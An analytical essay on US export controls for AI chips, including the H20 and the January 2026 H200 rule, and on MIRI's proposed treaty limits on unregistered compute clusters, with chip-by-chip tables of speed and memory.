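The first American limits on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that met two thresholds. A chip's speed multiplied by its bit length (TPP) had to reach 4,800, and its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 GB/s in total. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the second threshold excluded traffic with "volatile memories", so memory bandwidth did not affect whether a chip was controlled. NVIDIA's A100 just met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and an NVLink bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s.

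The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the limits mainly by citing China's military use of supercomputers, including to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. A supercomputer needs fast chips and fast links between them, which may be why the Bureau tested for both.

Because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both the computing speed and link bandwidth limits, a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either figure. NVIDIA's H800, announced in March 2023, kept the H100's full speed in the formats that AI uses, more than three times the limit, but cut NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. The United States stopped exports of the H800 about seven months later. An April 2025 analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP) cites DeepSeek's account of training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months, so the slower links evidently did not prevent a large training run.

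### Performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau replaced the link test with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor die in square millimetres. It wanted to cover chips that were below the 2022 limits but "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quoted it. A chip is controlled if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

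| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density limit stops buyers from getting around the speed limit with many small chips. A quarter of an H100 die would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800, but the control would still cover it because its density would be about 19, the same as the whole die's. The A100 is again just above the density limit of 5.92, at about 6.0.

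NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, falls under none of the rows. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400. NVIDIA used a full-size Hopper die of 814 square millimetres but disabled most of its arithmetic, so the chip's density is only about 2.9, just under 3.2. None of these limits covered memory, and the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 GB compared with 80 GB) and higher memory bandwidth (4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s).

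### Why a slow chip could run models faster

An H20 has 15% of an H100's TPP, yet the Institute for Progress reports that it runs models about 20% faster. The 20% figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published it in November 2023, before the H20 went on sale, so it was probably calculated rather than measured. It almost exactly matches the H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth (4,000 GB/s against 3,350 GB/s).

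For example, a model with 70 billion parameters in FP8 takes up 70 GB, so it fits on either chip. To generate one token, the chip has to read all 70 GB from memory and perform about 140 billion operations.

| | H20 | H100 SXM |
|---|---|---|
| Times per second it can fetch the model | 57 | 48 |
| Tokens per second its arithmetic allows | 2,100 | 14,100 |

With one user, both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, and the H20 generates text 19% faster. But operators usually serve many users at once, because the chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for a batch of requests. In this simple calculation, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. The calculation leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip also has to fetch and cannot share between users. Including those records would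 extend the H20's lead to larger batches. The 20% figure is therefore plausible for many uses, but it doesn't show that the H20 is faster in general.

The Institute for Progress argued that this gap in the rules had become more serious because developing models now involved running them. Developers run existing models to generate training data, and reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts at a task and scoring them. Newer models also use far more compute to reason through each answer. Analysts cited in the institute's report expected running models to take 4.5 times as much compute as training them by 2026.

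Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. The Institute for Progress said this was, by chip count, more than six times the size of xAI's Colossus, which then had about 200,000 chips, mostly H100s. The order equaled about 200,000 H100s by TPP, roughly one Colossus, but about 1.6 million H100s by memory bandwidth. An official who looked only at TPP would have underestimated the order eightfold for work limited by memory bandwidth, which is what the H20 does best.

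### From memory stacks to the H20

The Bureau had started to control memory a few months earlier. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) covers HBM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. News of the plan leaked nearly six months before the rule appeared in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

The control applied to HBM sold separately, not to HBM inside a chip's package. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to import memory stacks but could still import H20s containing them. The exemption had some logic because nobody can remove the stacks from an H20 and put them in a Chinese chip, but a buyer can run models on the H20 without removing them.

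The government closed this gap with a private instruction. On 9 April 2025 it told NVIDIA that exports of the H20 to China would need a licence, as would any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a securities filing by NVIDIA (2025). The H20 itself was the reference chip, so any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth needed a licence, however slow its arithmetic. The filing gives no figures and does not explain how to combine the two bandwidths, so a reader would have to ask the Bureau whether a chip with slightly less of each was covered. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, according to Fortune (2025). In May, NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and related commitments.

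The legal basis was a set of US rules that forbid exporting many kinds of chip to China for use in a "supercomputer", defined as a system that can perform 200 petaFLOP/s (2 × 10^17 operations per second) in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. NVIDIA's filing describes a risk that buyers would use H20s in such a system or divert them to one. The Institute for Progress had already argued that they almost certainly would. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach the limit, so the three companies that placed the order would have had to split it among nearly 500 separate sites to comply.

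The figure of 2,700 is based on the H20's speed of 74 TFLOP/s in TF32, an NVIDIA format that, despite its name, keeps only 19 bits of each number. In true 32-bit arithmetic the H20 reaches 44 TFLOP/s, so the limit would be about 4,500 chips and the order would need about 290 sites. The argument still holds, because no company would choose to build 290 small data centres when it could build a few large ones.

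The Institute for Progress also proposed two permanent fixes. The Bureau could control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM if that HBM would need a licence when sold separately, which would reuse existing definitions. Or it could add memory bandwidth to its list of chip limits, which would be easier to adjust over time. Nine months later the Bureau adopted a limit on memory bandwidth, but as part of a rule that made exports easier.

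### The rule of January 2026

In late July 2025 the government signalled it might let NVIDIA sell the H20 to China after all, according to Fortune (2025). In December President Trump said NVIDIA could also sell the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The rule implementing this took effect on 15 January 2026.

Chips above the 2023 limits still need a licence, but officials now review the application case by case if the chip is below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments from any other country still face a presumption of refusal.

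The Bureau of Industry and Security counts memory chips both inside and outside the package towards total DRAM bandwidth, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by moving memory out of the package. Memory that the chip reaches over a network link can count towards interconnect bandwidth instead. Every connection to memory therefore counts towards one total or the other, but the rule limits only DRAM bandwidth. In principle, a chip that fetched some of its data over very fast links could exceed 6,500 GB/s overall and still qualify. This would be unattractive with current hardware, since the H200's NVLink carries 900 GB/s, compared with 4,800 GB/s for its own memory.

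Exporters must report memory capacity, interconnect bandwidth and peak power consumption, but the rule limits none of them. A chip with the H200's speed and memory bandwidth but ten times its memory capacity would still qualify. The Bureau does not explain why it set no limits on these measures. Leaving capacity unlimited is consistent with a concern about how fast a chip can run models, because capacity mainly determines how large a model fits on a given number of chips, and a buyer can make up for low capacity by linking more chips.

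The independent laboratory that checks each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample that it chooses instead of every chip. It must confirm that the chips are "at or below" the specifications in the application, which is harder for TPP than for memory capacity. TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak, and chips usually perform below that peak in tests. If a chip reached 80% of its peak in a test, a measured TPP of 20,000 would mean a true TPP of 25,000, well over the limit. The laboratory could miss this if it only measured speed, so it would also need to check the chip's design and clock speed.

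The other important condition limits the total TPP of a given chip that a company can send to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. This cap does more than the two limits to prevent another H800 or H20, because a chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

The Bureau's summary adds that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, but the amended regulations do not include this condition. A chip launched in late 2026 with a TPP of 20,900 could therefore qualify under the regulations once it had been sold to American buyers, but not under the summary.

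### The H200 and its "equivalents"

In the same summary, the Bureau describes the eligible chips as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips", but the limits are considerably looser than that. The table gives each chip's specifications as a share of the limits.

| Chip | TPP | Share of 21,000 | Memory bandwidth | Share of 6,500 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 GB/s | 62% |
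| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 15,832 | 75% | 3,350 GB/s | 52% |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 GB/s | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,800 | 99% | about 6,000 GB/s | 92% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 GB/s | 123% |

The limits are 33% above the H200's TPP and 35% above its memory bandwidth, but only 1% and 8% above the MI325X's. Officials probably wanted one pair of limits that allowed both chips, so they based the limits on the faster MI325X. Applying the same 1% and 8% margins to the H200 would have given limits of about 16,000 TPP and 5,200 GB/s, both of which the MI325X exceeds. The MI325X is only loosely "equivalent" to the H200, with 31% more TPP, 25% more bandwidth, and 256 GB of memory compared with the H200's 141 GB.

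The difference matters most for comparisons with Chinese chips. According to IFP, the H200 has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. A chip at the two limits would have about 75% more processing power than the 910C and twice its bandwidth. Huawei does not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

None of the chips in the table fails on bandwidth alone. The B200 fails both tests, and the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip that President Trump refused to let NVIDIA sell to China, would fail on its TPP of 30,000. For now, the bandwidth limit is a precaution against a chip like the H20 but with newer memory. Such a chip would pass on TPP but run models faster than the H200.

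The Bureau's stated reasons do not explain either number. It says the change is needed to gain the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said they "should evolve with changes in technology" and that supervised H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). These reasons support allowing some sales, but they would apply equally well to a TPP limit of 17,000 or 25,000. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 that the Bureau set in 2022 to keep chips out of Chinese weapons research.

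### How much computing power the limits admit

The limits on each chip determine which products China can buy, and the 50% cap determines how many. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that China could buy 850,000 H200s, half the number bought by American customers. CNAS started from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hopper chips sold by the end of 2025, judged from the sales dates that 2 million were H200s, and assumed that American customers had bought about 85% of those, or 1.7 million.

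| Source | What it estimates | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | H200s allowed under the cap | up to 850,000 | Chips |
| CNAS | H200s and MI325Xs allowed | about 890,000 | H200s, by FP8 speed |
| CNAS | All newly eligible chips | 2.3 million | H200s |
| CNAS | China's own production in 2026 | 390,000 | H200s, by TPP |
| IFP | American lead with unlimited H200 sales, Blackwells in FP8 | 1.3 to 4.0 times | B300s, by FP8 speed |
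| IFP | The same, with Blackwells in FP4 | 2.1 to 6.7 times | B300s, by FP8 speed |

CNAS expected the government to approve only the H200 and the MI325X, because they are the only chips that both qualify under the rule and are subject to the new 25% tariff. The government can collect the tariff when NVIDIA brings the chips into the United States for required testing. CNAS suggests this avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. If officials also approved H100s and AMD's other eligible chips, the total would rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

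The figure of 890,000 is more than twice CNAS's estimate of what Chinese factories will produce in 2026. CNAS averaged two forecasts, 300,000 and 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, and added 100,000 of a newer Huawei chip. Under the higher forecast, China would make about 560,000 H200-equivalents and the imports would add 160% to its supply. Under the lower one, they would add nearly 400%. The cap is generous by either forecast, but it equals only about 6% of the 13.9 million H100-equivalents that IFP estimates American companies made in 2025.

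All of these estimates measure only arithmetic performance. Because an H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth than an H100, 850,000 H200s could read data from memory as fast as 1.2 million H100s. CNAS's figure therefore understates how much the chips would help China run models. The Bureau introduced a bandwidth limit to address this problem.

In a December 2025 report, IFP estimated how far H200 exports would reduce the American lead in computing power made in 2026. The January rule did not exist yet, so IFP modelled sales without a cap. It expected the lead, 21 to 49 times without exports, to fall to between 1.3 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the use of FP4. (The report's summary gives the low end as 1.2.) These estimates overstate the effect of the January rule, but they describe what could happen if the government removed the cap.

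IFP's price comparison helps explain why an older chip would still be valuable. An H200 gives about 70% as much FP8 speed per dollar as NVIDIA's B300, so a Chinese developer could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for around 50% more money. IFP expected the Chinese government to subsidise at least part of the extra cost. The two chips give about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

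CNAS doubted that the other safeguards would work. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need. But the H200 uses the same manufacturing process as Blackwell chips, and the main suppliers of HBM had already sold their entire output for 2026. Exporters must also show that military users will not get access, which is difficult to check once the chips are in China. Huawei probably obtained nearly three million Taiwanese-made chips through a front company. CNAS recommended adding location checks to the chips, and noted that officials can change the rule or approve exceptions at their discretion.

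### What happened after January

Far fewer chips reached China than the cap allowed, at least at first. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told companies to buy them only when necessary. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

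Sales then picked up. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If all 600,000 chips had come from that quarter's sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, while MIRI's price for 16 H100s works out at about $31,000 each. NVIDIA may not have counted most of them as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong. On 17 November, NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China but gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

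The Bureau of Industry and Security published its next major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the day before. Besides limiting remote computing power, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also removes an exception that had let exporters send limited amounts of computing power to each buyer without a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's list of changes does not include the compute limit of 21,000 or the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s.

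The new rule's threshold for data centres is a total TPP of 12 million, regardless of memory. It counts only chips in the Bureau's main category for advanced chips, and the Institute for Progress places the H20 in a lower one. A data centre in a third country could therefore apparently offer Chinese companies any number of H20s without reaching the threshold. Even if H20s counted, 12 million TPP would allow about 5,070 of them, which have eight times the memory bandwidth of the 758 H100s with the same total TPP.

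## One reference chip for compute and memory

Both of MIRI's cluster limits correspond to 16 H100s, which together perform 15,840 TFLOP/s in FP16 and hold 1,280 GB of memory. The US export limits of January 2026 are also just above a single chip, AMD's MI325X, on both measures, although the Bureau of Industry and Security did not give that as its reason. Using one chip for both limits has advantages, but it makes MIRI's rule much stricter for some chips than "16 H100-equivalents" suggests.

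MIRI has not published an argument for using one reference chip for both compute and memory, so the argument below is a reconstruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends the H100 as a measure of speed in its notes. The April 2026 announcement took its memory figure from the same chip without discussing alternatives. The chip counts below are calculated from manufacturers' specifications, and MIRI has published no such list.

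### The argument for one chip

An owner avoids registration only by staying within both limits, so together they define the largest cluster that can go unregistered. If both limits are based on 16 H100s, that cluster is two ordinary eight-chip servers that people can buy. Negotiators can then judge a single cluster that costs about $500,000, needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP in FP8 at 50% utilisation, and has enough memory to train a model with roughly 80 billion parameters. If they decide that unmonitored owners may have such a cluster, they have set both limits.

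The decision also covers hardware that negotiators have never examined. Whatever chips an unregistered cluster contains, it cannot be faster than 16 H100s or hold more data. This assumes that speed and memory determine how dangerous a cluster is, which is only roughly true. For example, seven of NVIDIA's B200s fit within both limits. Their combined memory bandwidth is only about 4% higher than that of 16 H100s, but they can also calculate in FP4, at a combined 63,000 TFLOP/s. The H100s reach at most about 31,700 TFLOP/s, in FP8. If developers learn to train large models in FP4, the seven B200s could finish a run in about half the time the H100s would take.

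Limits taken from different chips could allow clusters that nobody had considered. A drafter might combine the speed of 16 H100s with the memory of 16 MI325Xs, which is 4,096 GB. Within that speed limit, neither chip comes close to the memory limit, since 16 H100s hold only 1,280 GB and 12 MI325Xs, the most allowed, hold 3,072 GB. But 50 of NVIDIA's older A100s, in the 80 GB version, would fall just under both limits, at 15,600 TFLOP/s and 4,000 GB. They could train a model three times as large as 16 H100s could. A drafter who had studied only the two newer chips might not notice that the rule allowed this.

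The most obvious mixture, which takes speed from 16 H100s and memory from 16 H200s, does not have this problem. The two chips are equally fast, so the mixed limits, including 2,256 GB of memory, are those of 16 H200s, which people can buy. The limits would be misleading only if people still called them a 16-H100 limit. MIRI therefore cannot use the one-chip principle to choose between memory limits of 1,280 GB and 2,256 GB, because both satisfy it.

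The remaining advantage is simplicity. "Sixteen H100s" is easy to explain to a legislator, and an owner of H100s only has to count them. The chip is also familiar. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 consisted mainly of chips from the H100's generation. Inspectors could easily get an H100 to test their measuring software on.

Changing the rule is simple too. If the treaty's technical body cut the limit from 16 chips to eight, both numbers would halve, to 7,920 TFLOP/s and 640 GB. This could matter in an emergency, when the body's head can change the size of a covered cluster immediately and would not want to debate two figures. The draft describes all its numbers as guesses that need further study, and suggests that such details might not belong in the agreement itself. It compares them to the inspection arrangements under the Non-Proliferation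 Treaty, which each country settled separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Simplicity is a weaker argument for a single reference chip than it seems, because anyone whose cluster contains other chips has to work with separate compute and memory numbers whether or not both come from the same chip. The better argument is that negotiators can reach a judgement about one real machine and apply it to everything smaller.

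### Which limit each chip reaches first

Dividing 15,840 by a chip's FP16 speed and 1,280 by its memory gives two numbers. The smaller one, rounded down, is the most chips of that type that an owner can keep without registering them.

An H100 performs about 12.4 TFLOP/s per gigabyte of memory. Chips with a lower ratio reach the memory limit first, and chips with a higher ratio reach the compute limit first. The table applies this comparison to ten chips.

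| Chip | Speed in FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Speed per GB | Chips needed to exceed speed limit | Chips needed to exceed memory limit | Largest unregistered cluster, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 990 | 80 | 12.4 | 17 | 17 | 16.0 |
| NVIDIA H100 NVL | 835.5 | 94 | 8.9 | 19 | 14 | 11.0 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 990 | 141 | 7.0 | 17 | 10 | 9.0 |
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 80 | 3.9 | 51 | 17 | 5.0 |
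| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 96 | 1.5 | 108 | 14 | 1.9 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 256 | 5.1 | 13 | 6 | 6.6 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 12.5 | 8 | 8 | 15.9 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 2,500 | 186 | 13.4 | 7 | 7 | 15.2 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,250 | 288 | 7.8 | 8 | 5 | 9.1 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 28.7 | 18 | 41 | 15.8 |

The speeds of the three Blackwell chips assume that they run FP16 at half their FP8 speed, as the H100 does. The B200's memory is one eighth of the 1,440 GB that NVIDIA's *DGX B200* lists for an eight-chip server. The GB200's memory is 1/72 of the 13.4 TB that NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists for a 72-chip rack.

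For six of the ten chips in the table, an owner reaches the memory limit before the speed limit. An owner can keep up to nine H200s, five MI325Xs or 16 A100s, which is between 5 and 9 H100-equivalents of speed. The memory limit holds H20s to less than 2 H100-equivalents, and H100 NVLs, which share the reference chip's name, to 11.

The usual explanation would be that the H100 has little memory for its speed. That is true compared with the A100, since NVIDIA roughly tripled the speed from one generation to the next and kept the memory at 80 GB. *Memory*, a case study of training on the H100's generation, describes memory as "pretty tight" for DeepSeek's V3 model, which the company trained on 2,048 H800s, each with as much memory as an H100. IFP reports that when an H100 runs Llama 2 70B, the model's parameters leave little of the 80 GB for the records of users' conversations, which limits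 how many requests the chip can handle at once.

The B200 and GB200, however, have almost the same ratio of memory to processing speed as the H100, or a slightly higher one. IFP notes that the H200 has more memory for its processing speed than Blackwell chips do. An owner of B200s reaches both limits at the eighth chip, so MIRI's memory amendment changed nothing for the most common Blackwell server. The B300 has the same FP16 speed as the B200 but 60% more memory, so its owner reaches the memory limit first if speed is measured in FP16. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300*, the B300 server's dense FP4 speed is 1.5 times that of the B200 server. If speed is measured by the chip's highest total processing performance, the owner reaches both limits at the fifth chip.

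Like the H200, most chips from other makers reach the memory limit before the speed limit. gentic.news lists Amazon's Trainium2 with 96 GB and Google's TPU v5p with 95 GB, so 14 of either would exceed the memory limit. To reach the speed limit first, each chip would need more than about 1,220 TFLOP/s in FP16, well above an H100, and neither is that fast. The TPU v6e is the exception. A pod of 32, which MIRI's draft gives as an example of a covered cluster, exceeds only the speed limit because it holds just 1,024 GB.

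### What this means for whole servers

Companies usually buy these accelerators in servers of eight, so the practical question is how many servers an owner can keep.

| Eight-chip server | Memory | Unregistered servers, speed limit only | Unregistered servers, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 640 GB | 2 | 2 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 2 | 1 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 640 GB | 6 | 2 |
| MI325X | 2,048 GB | 1 | 0 |
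| B200 | 1,440 GB | 0 | 0 |

A university laboratory with three A100 servers, whose chips date from 2020, had 7.6 H100-equivalents and no duties under the 2025 definition. The current definition counts its 1,920 GB of memory, so the laboratory has to register and might have to move the servers to a declared site.

Such a laboratory could not train a dangerous model quickly. At 50% utilisation, the largest unregistered cluster of H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP in FP8. Nine H200s would take 3.6 years, five MI325Xs about five years, and thirteen H20s more than 16 years. NVIDIA's *H100 Tensor Core GPU* presents FP8 as new in the H100's generation, so the A100s would have to use a 16-bit format, in which 16 of them would take nearly 13 years. Slowing large runs therefore does not justify holding these owners to fewer chips than the speed limit allows. The justification has to come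 entirely from distributed training, which is why MIRI added the memory limit.

### What the memory limit costs an evader

MIRI estimates that its amendment would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and force the evader to use five times as many sites. The fivefold increase implies that the evader would otherwise have used chips with a lot of memory for their speed. The amendment would cut the number of chips allowed per site from 50 to 16 for A100s, a factor of 3.1, and from 107 to 13 for H20s, a factor of 8.2. MIRI's factor of five lies between these, but the announcement does not name the chip that its simulated evader buys.

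An evader who already uses H100s is unaffected, because the limit is still 16 of them. The table below gives the number of sites needed to assemble 1,600 H100-equivalents if each site holds as many chips as the limit allows.

| Chip | Sites, speed limit only | Sites, both limits |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 100 | 100 |
| B200 | 101 | 101 |
| H200 | 100 | 178 |
| MI325X | 102 | 244 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 102 | 318 |
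| H20 | 101 | 824 |

The amendment therefore pushes evaders towards the reference chip and others with a similar ratio. This always happens when both limits come from one chip, since no other chip fits them so exactly. The amendment still serves its purpose, because an H100 site has only 1,280 GB and can train only a fairly small model by itself. MIRI's figures are presumably for evaders who want larger models, who have to either split a model between sites or buy more sites than before. But the amendment raises the cost of secret training only for people who would have wanted the extra memory.

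Limiting memory capacity also roughly limits bandwidth, because high-bandwidth memory tends to add both together. MIRI does not mention this benefit. Under the speed limit alone, an owner could keep 107 H20s, which read their memory eight times as fast as 16 H100s. The memory limit reduces this to 13 H20s, which read 52,000 GB/s, slightly less than the 53,600 GB/s of 16 H100s. Among the chips in the first table, only the B200 exceeds the reference machine's bandwidth, by 4%. A separate bandwidth limit based on the same 16 H100s would change little at present, cutting the number of B200s allowed from seven to six.

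### Deriving the two limits separately

The most serious objection is that the speed limit controls how long a training run takes, while the memory limit controls how large a model one site can train. A machine that is about right for setting one limit may not be right for setting the other.

MIRI has not published a separate calculation for memory, but formulas that developers already use make one possible. Training takes about 6 × P × D operations for P parameters and D tokens. If a developer uses k tokens per parameter, D = k × P, so the largest model that fits within a compute limit C has:

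P = √(C ÷ 6k)

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's prohibition level, would have about 65 billion parameters and need about 1,050 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. The common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives 91 billion parameters and 1,460 GB. MIRI's figure of 1,280 GB lies between these two estimates.

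So a separate derivation, starting from the size of training run that MIRI wants to prevent, gives roughly the number that MIRI took from the H100. This is good support for the number but weak support for the method, because there is no general reason why 16 H100s should have just enough memory to train a model at the prohibited scale. If MIRI had based its draft on the A100 or MI325X, the same method would have given a memory limit two or three times too high by this calculation.

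The calculation is also rough. It leaves out activations, which can double the memory needed. A mixture-of-experts model takes more memory for the same number of operations, because a site must also store the inactive parameters. An evader could train a smaller model on far more text than usual, which no memory limit would prevent.

Someone aiming at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, would normally want about 10,500 GB of memory for a model with about 650 billion parameters. That is eight times what an unregistered site could hold, so the memory limit would hinder large secret projects even if it were off by a factor of two.

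Under the formula, memory should scale with the square root of compute, so the two limits should not be scaled by the same factor. If new algorithms made runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP as dangerous as runs of 10^24 are now, MIRI would want to halve the speed limit. The formula would then reduce the memory limit by only 29%, from 1,280 GB to about 905 GB, but cutting 16 H100s to eight would reduce it to 640 GB.

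A single reference chip makes the memory test stricter than necessary when the limit falls and too loose when it rises. One online commenter suggested allowing 64 H100s. A single-chip baseline would then allow 5,120 GB, twice the 2,560 GB that square-root scaling gives. If MIRI changes its limit, it expects to lower it, so the error would probably be on the cautious side. But negotiators who wanted to start with a higher limit should not simply multiply the H100's memory by the number of chips.

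### A rule that covers more than its headline

The draft and its summaries describe the limit as 16 H100-equivalents, but most owners of ten H200s or six MI325Xs would not realise from that description that it applies to them. The $500,000 price that MIRI cites to reassure individuals is also a poor guide to who might own 17 second-hand A100s.

MIRI wanted the amendment to cover more hardware. The definition gives both totals and joins them with "or", so an owner who reads it has no excuse for counting only speed. But legislators and journalists will mostly repeat the headline, and an owner who learns of the rule from them could break it without knowing.

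MIRI could describe the limit as "the speed or the memory of 16 H100s". The treaty's technical body could also publish a list of common chips with the number of each that an owner may keep. Its inspectors would need such a list anyway, and drawing it up would force the body to decide which specifications to use where sources disagree. For example, NVIDIA's server page implies 180 GB for each B200, while gentic.news lists the chip at 192 GB. An owner could keep seven B200s at the lower figure but only six at the higher one.

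The GB200's specifications are even easier to misread. The rack's page lists 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 30.2 terabytes of "total fast memory", which also includes CPU memory. An inspector who divided the larger figure by the rack's 72 chips would get 419 GB per chip and conclude that four chips crossed the limit, when the correct number is seven.

Specified speeds are less dependable than specified capacities. The research firm SemiAnalysis spent five months testing AMD's MI300X, the predecessor of the MI325X, and concluded that its specifications did not represent the performance users could expect, although on paper it should have been far ahead of the H100 and H200 (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024, *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*). AMD's software may have improved since then. This hardly matters for AMD's chips under MIRI's rule, because memory decides the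 count, and six MI325Xs exceed 1,280 GB however well the software works. But the rule is strictest towards hardware that may also underperform, since five MI325Xs are worth 6.6 H100s on paper and possibly fewer in use.

### Other reference chips

If MIRI kept its speed limit at 15,840 TFLOP/s but took the ratio of memory to speed from another chip, the memory limit could range from about 1,180 GB to more than 4,000 GB. The next table compares the options. The third column assumes 16 bytes per parameter, and the remaining columns give the largest number of each chip that an owner could keep unregistered.

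| Reference chip | Memory limit | Largest model one site could train | H100s | H200s | MI325Xs | A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1,179 GB | 74 billion parameters | 14 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| B200 | 1,267 GB | 79 billion | 15 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| H100 | 1,280 GB | 80 billion | 16 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| H200 | 2,256 GB | 141 billion | 16 | 16 | 8 | 28 |
| MI325X | 3,119 GB | 195 billion | 16 | 16 | 12 | 38 |
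| A100 (80 GB) | 4,062 GB | 254 billion | 16 | 16 | 12 | 50 |

Replacing the H100 with the B200 would lower the memory limit by 1%, but two ordinary H100 servers would then be 13 GB over it, and their owner would have to register. A drafter who switched to the B200 should round the limit up to avoid this.

The H200 is the most tempting alternative. It would give owners of H100s and H200s the same allowance, 16 of either, which fits the headline much better. An eight-chip MI325X server would also be exempt. However, each unregistered site could train a model with 141 billion parameters. At Llama's ratio of tokens to parameters, training such a model would normally take about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times MIRI's prohibition level. The corresponding figure is 1.5 × 10^24 with the H100's memory and 1.5 × 10^25 with the A100's, which is so high that the memory limit would do little to hinder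 an evader. If MIRI's concern about distributed training is right, the H100 is a better choice than any chip below it in the table. Someone who thinks that training across many small sites will never work well could drop the memory limit, which would suit small owners better than any of these options.

Negotiators could also replace the two limits with one combined measure. The simplest would average a cluster's speed and memory, each counted in H100s, and require registration above 16. This would help owners of memory-heavy chips, who could keep 11 H200s, seven MI325Xs or 24 A100s without registering. But an average lets a cluster exceed one limit if it is far enough below the other. An owner could keep 24 of Google's TPU v6e chips, which have 22 H100-equivalents of speed but only 768 GB of memory. In a 16-bit format, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three years at 50% utilisation, compared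 with four years for 16 H100s. The weights would also be arbitrary, since nobody has measured how many gigabytes are as useful to an evader as one TFLOP/s, and the answer would change with the training method. With separate limits, MIRI doesn't have to choose weights, although using the H100 for both still fixes the ratio of memory to speed at which one limit takes over from the other.

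## Keeping the reference chip up to date

MIRI's treaty could last for decades, and the H100 will be obsolete long before then. That does little harm by itself, because a newer chip counts as more H100-equivalents. The limits still go out of date because newer chips make computing power cheaper, memory and speed improve at different rates, and better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

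### Faster and cheaper chips

Rahman (2024), writing for the research group Epoch AI, found that the computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years. If that trend continued from the H100's announcement in 2022, one chip would be as fast as 16 H100s by about 2031. MIRI's draft treaty would slow the trend by restricting research into faster chips, but only once it took effect.

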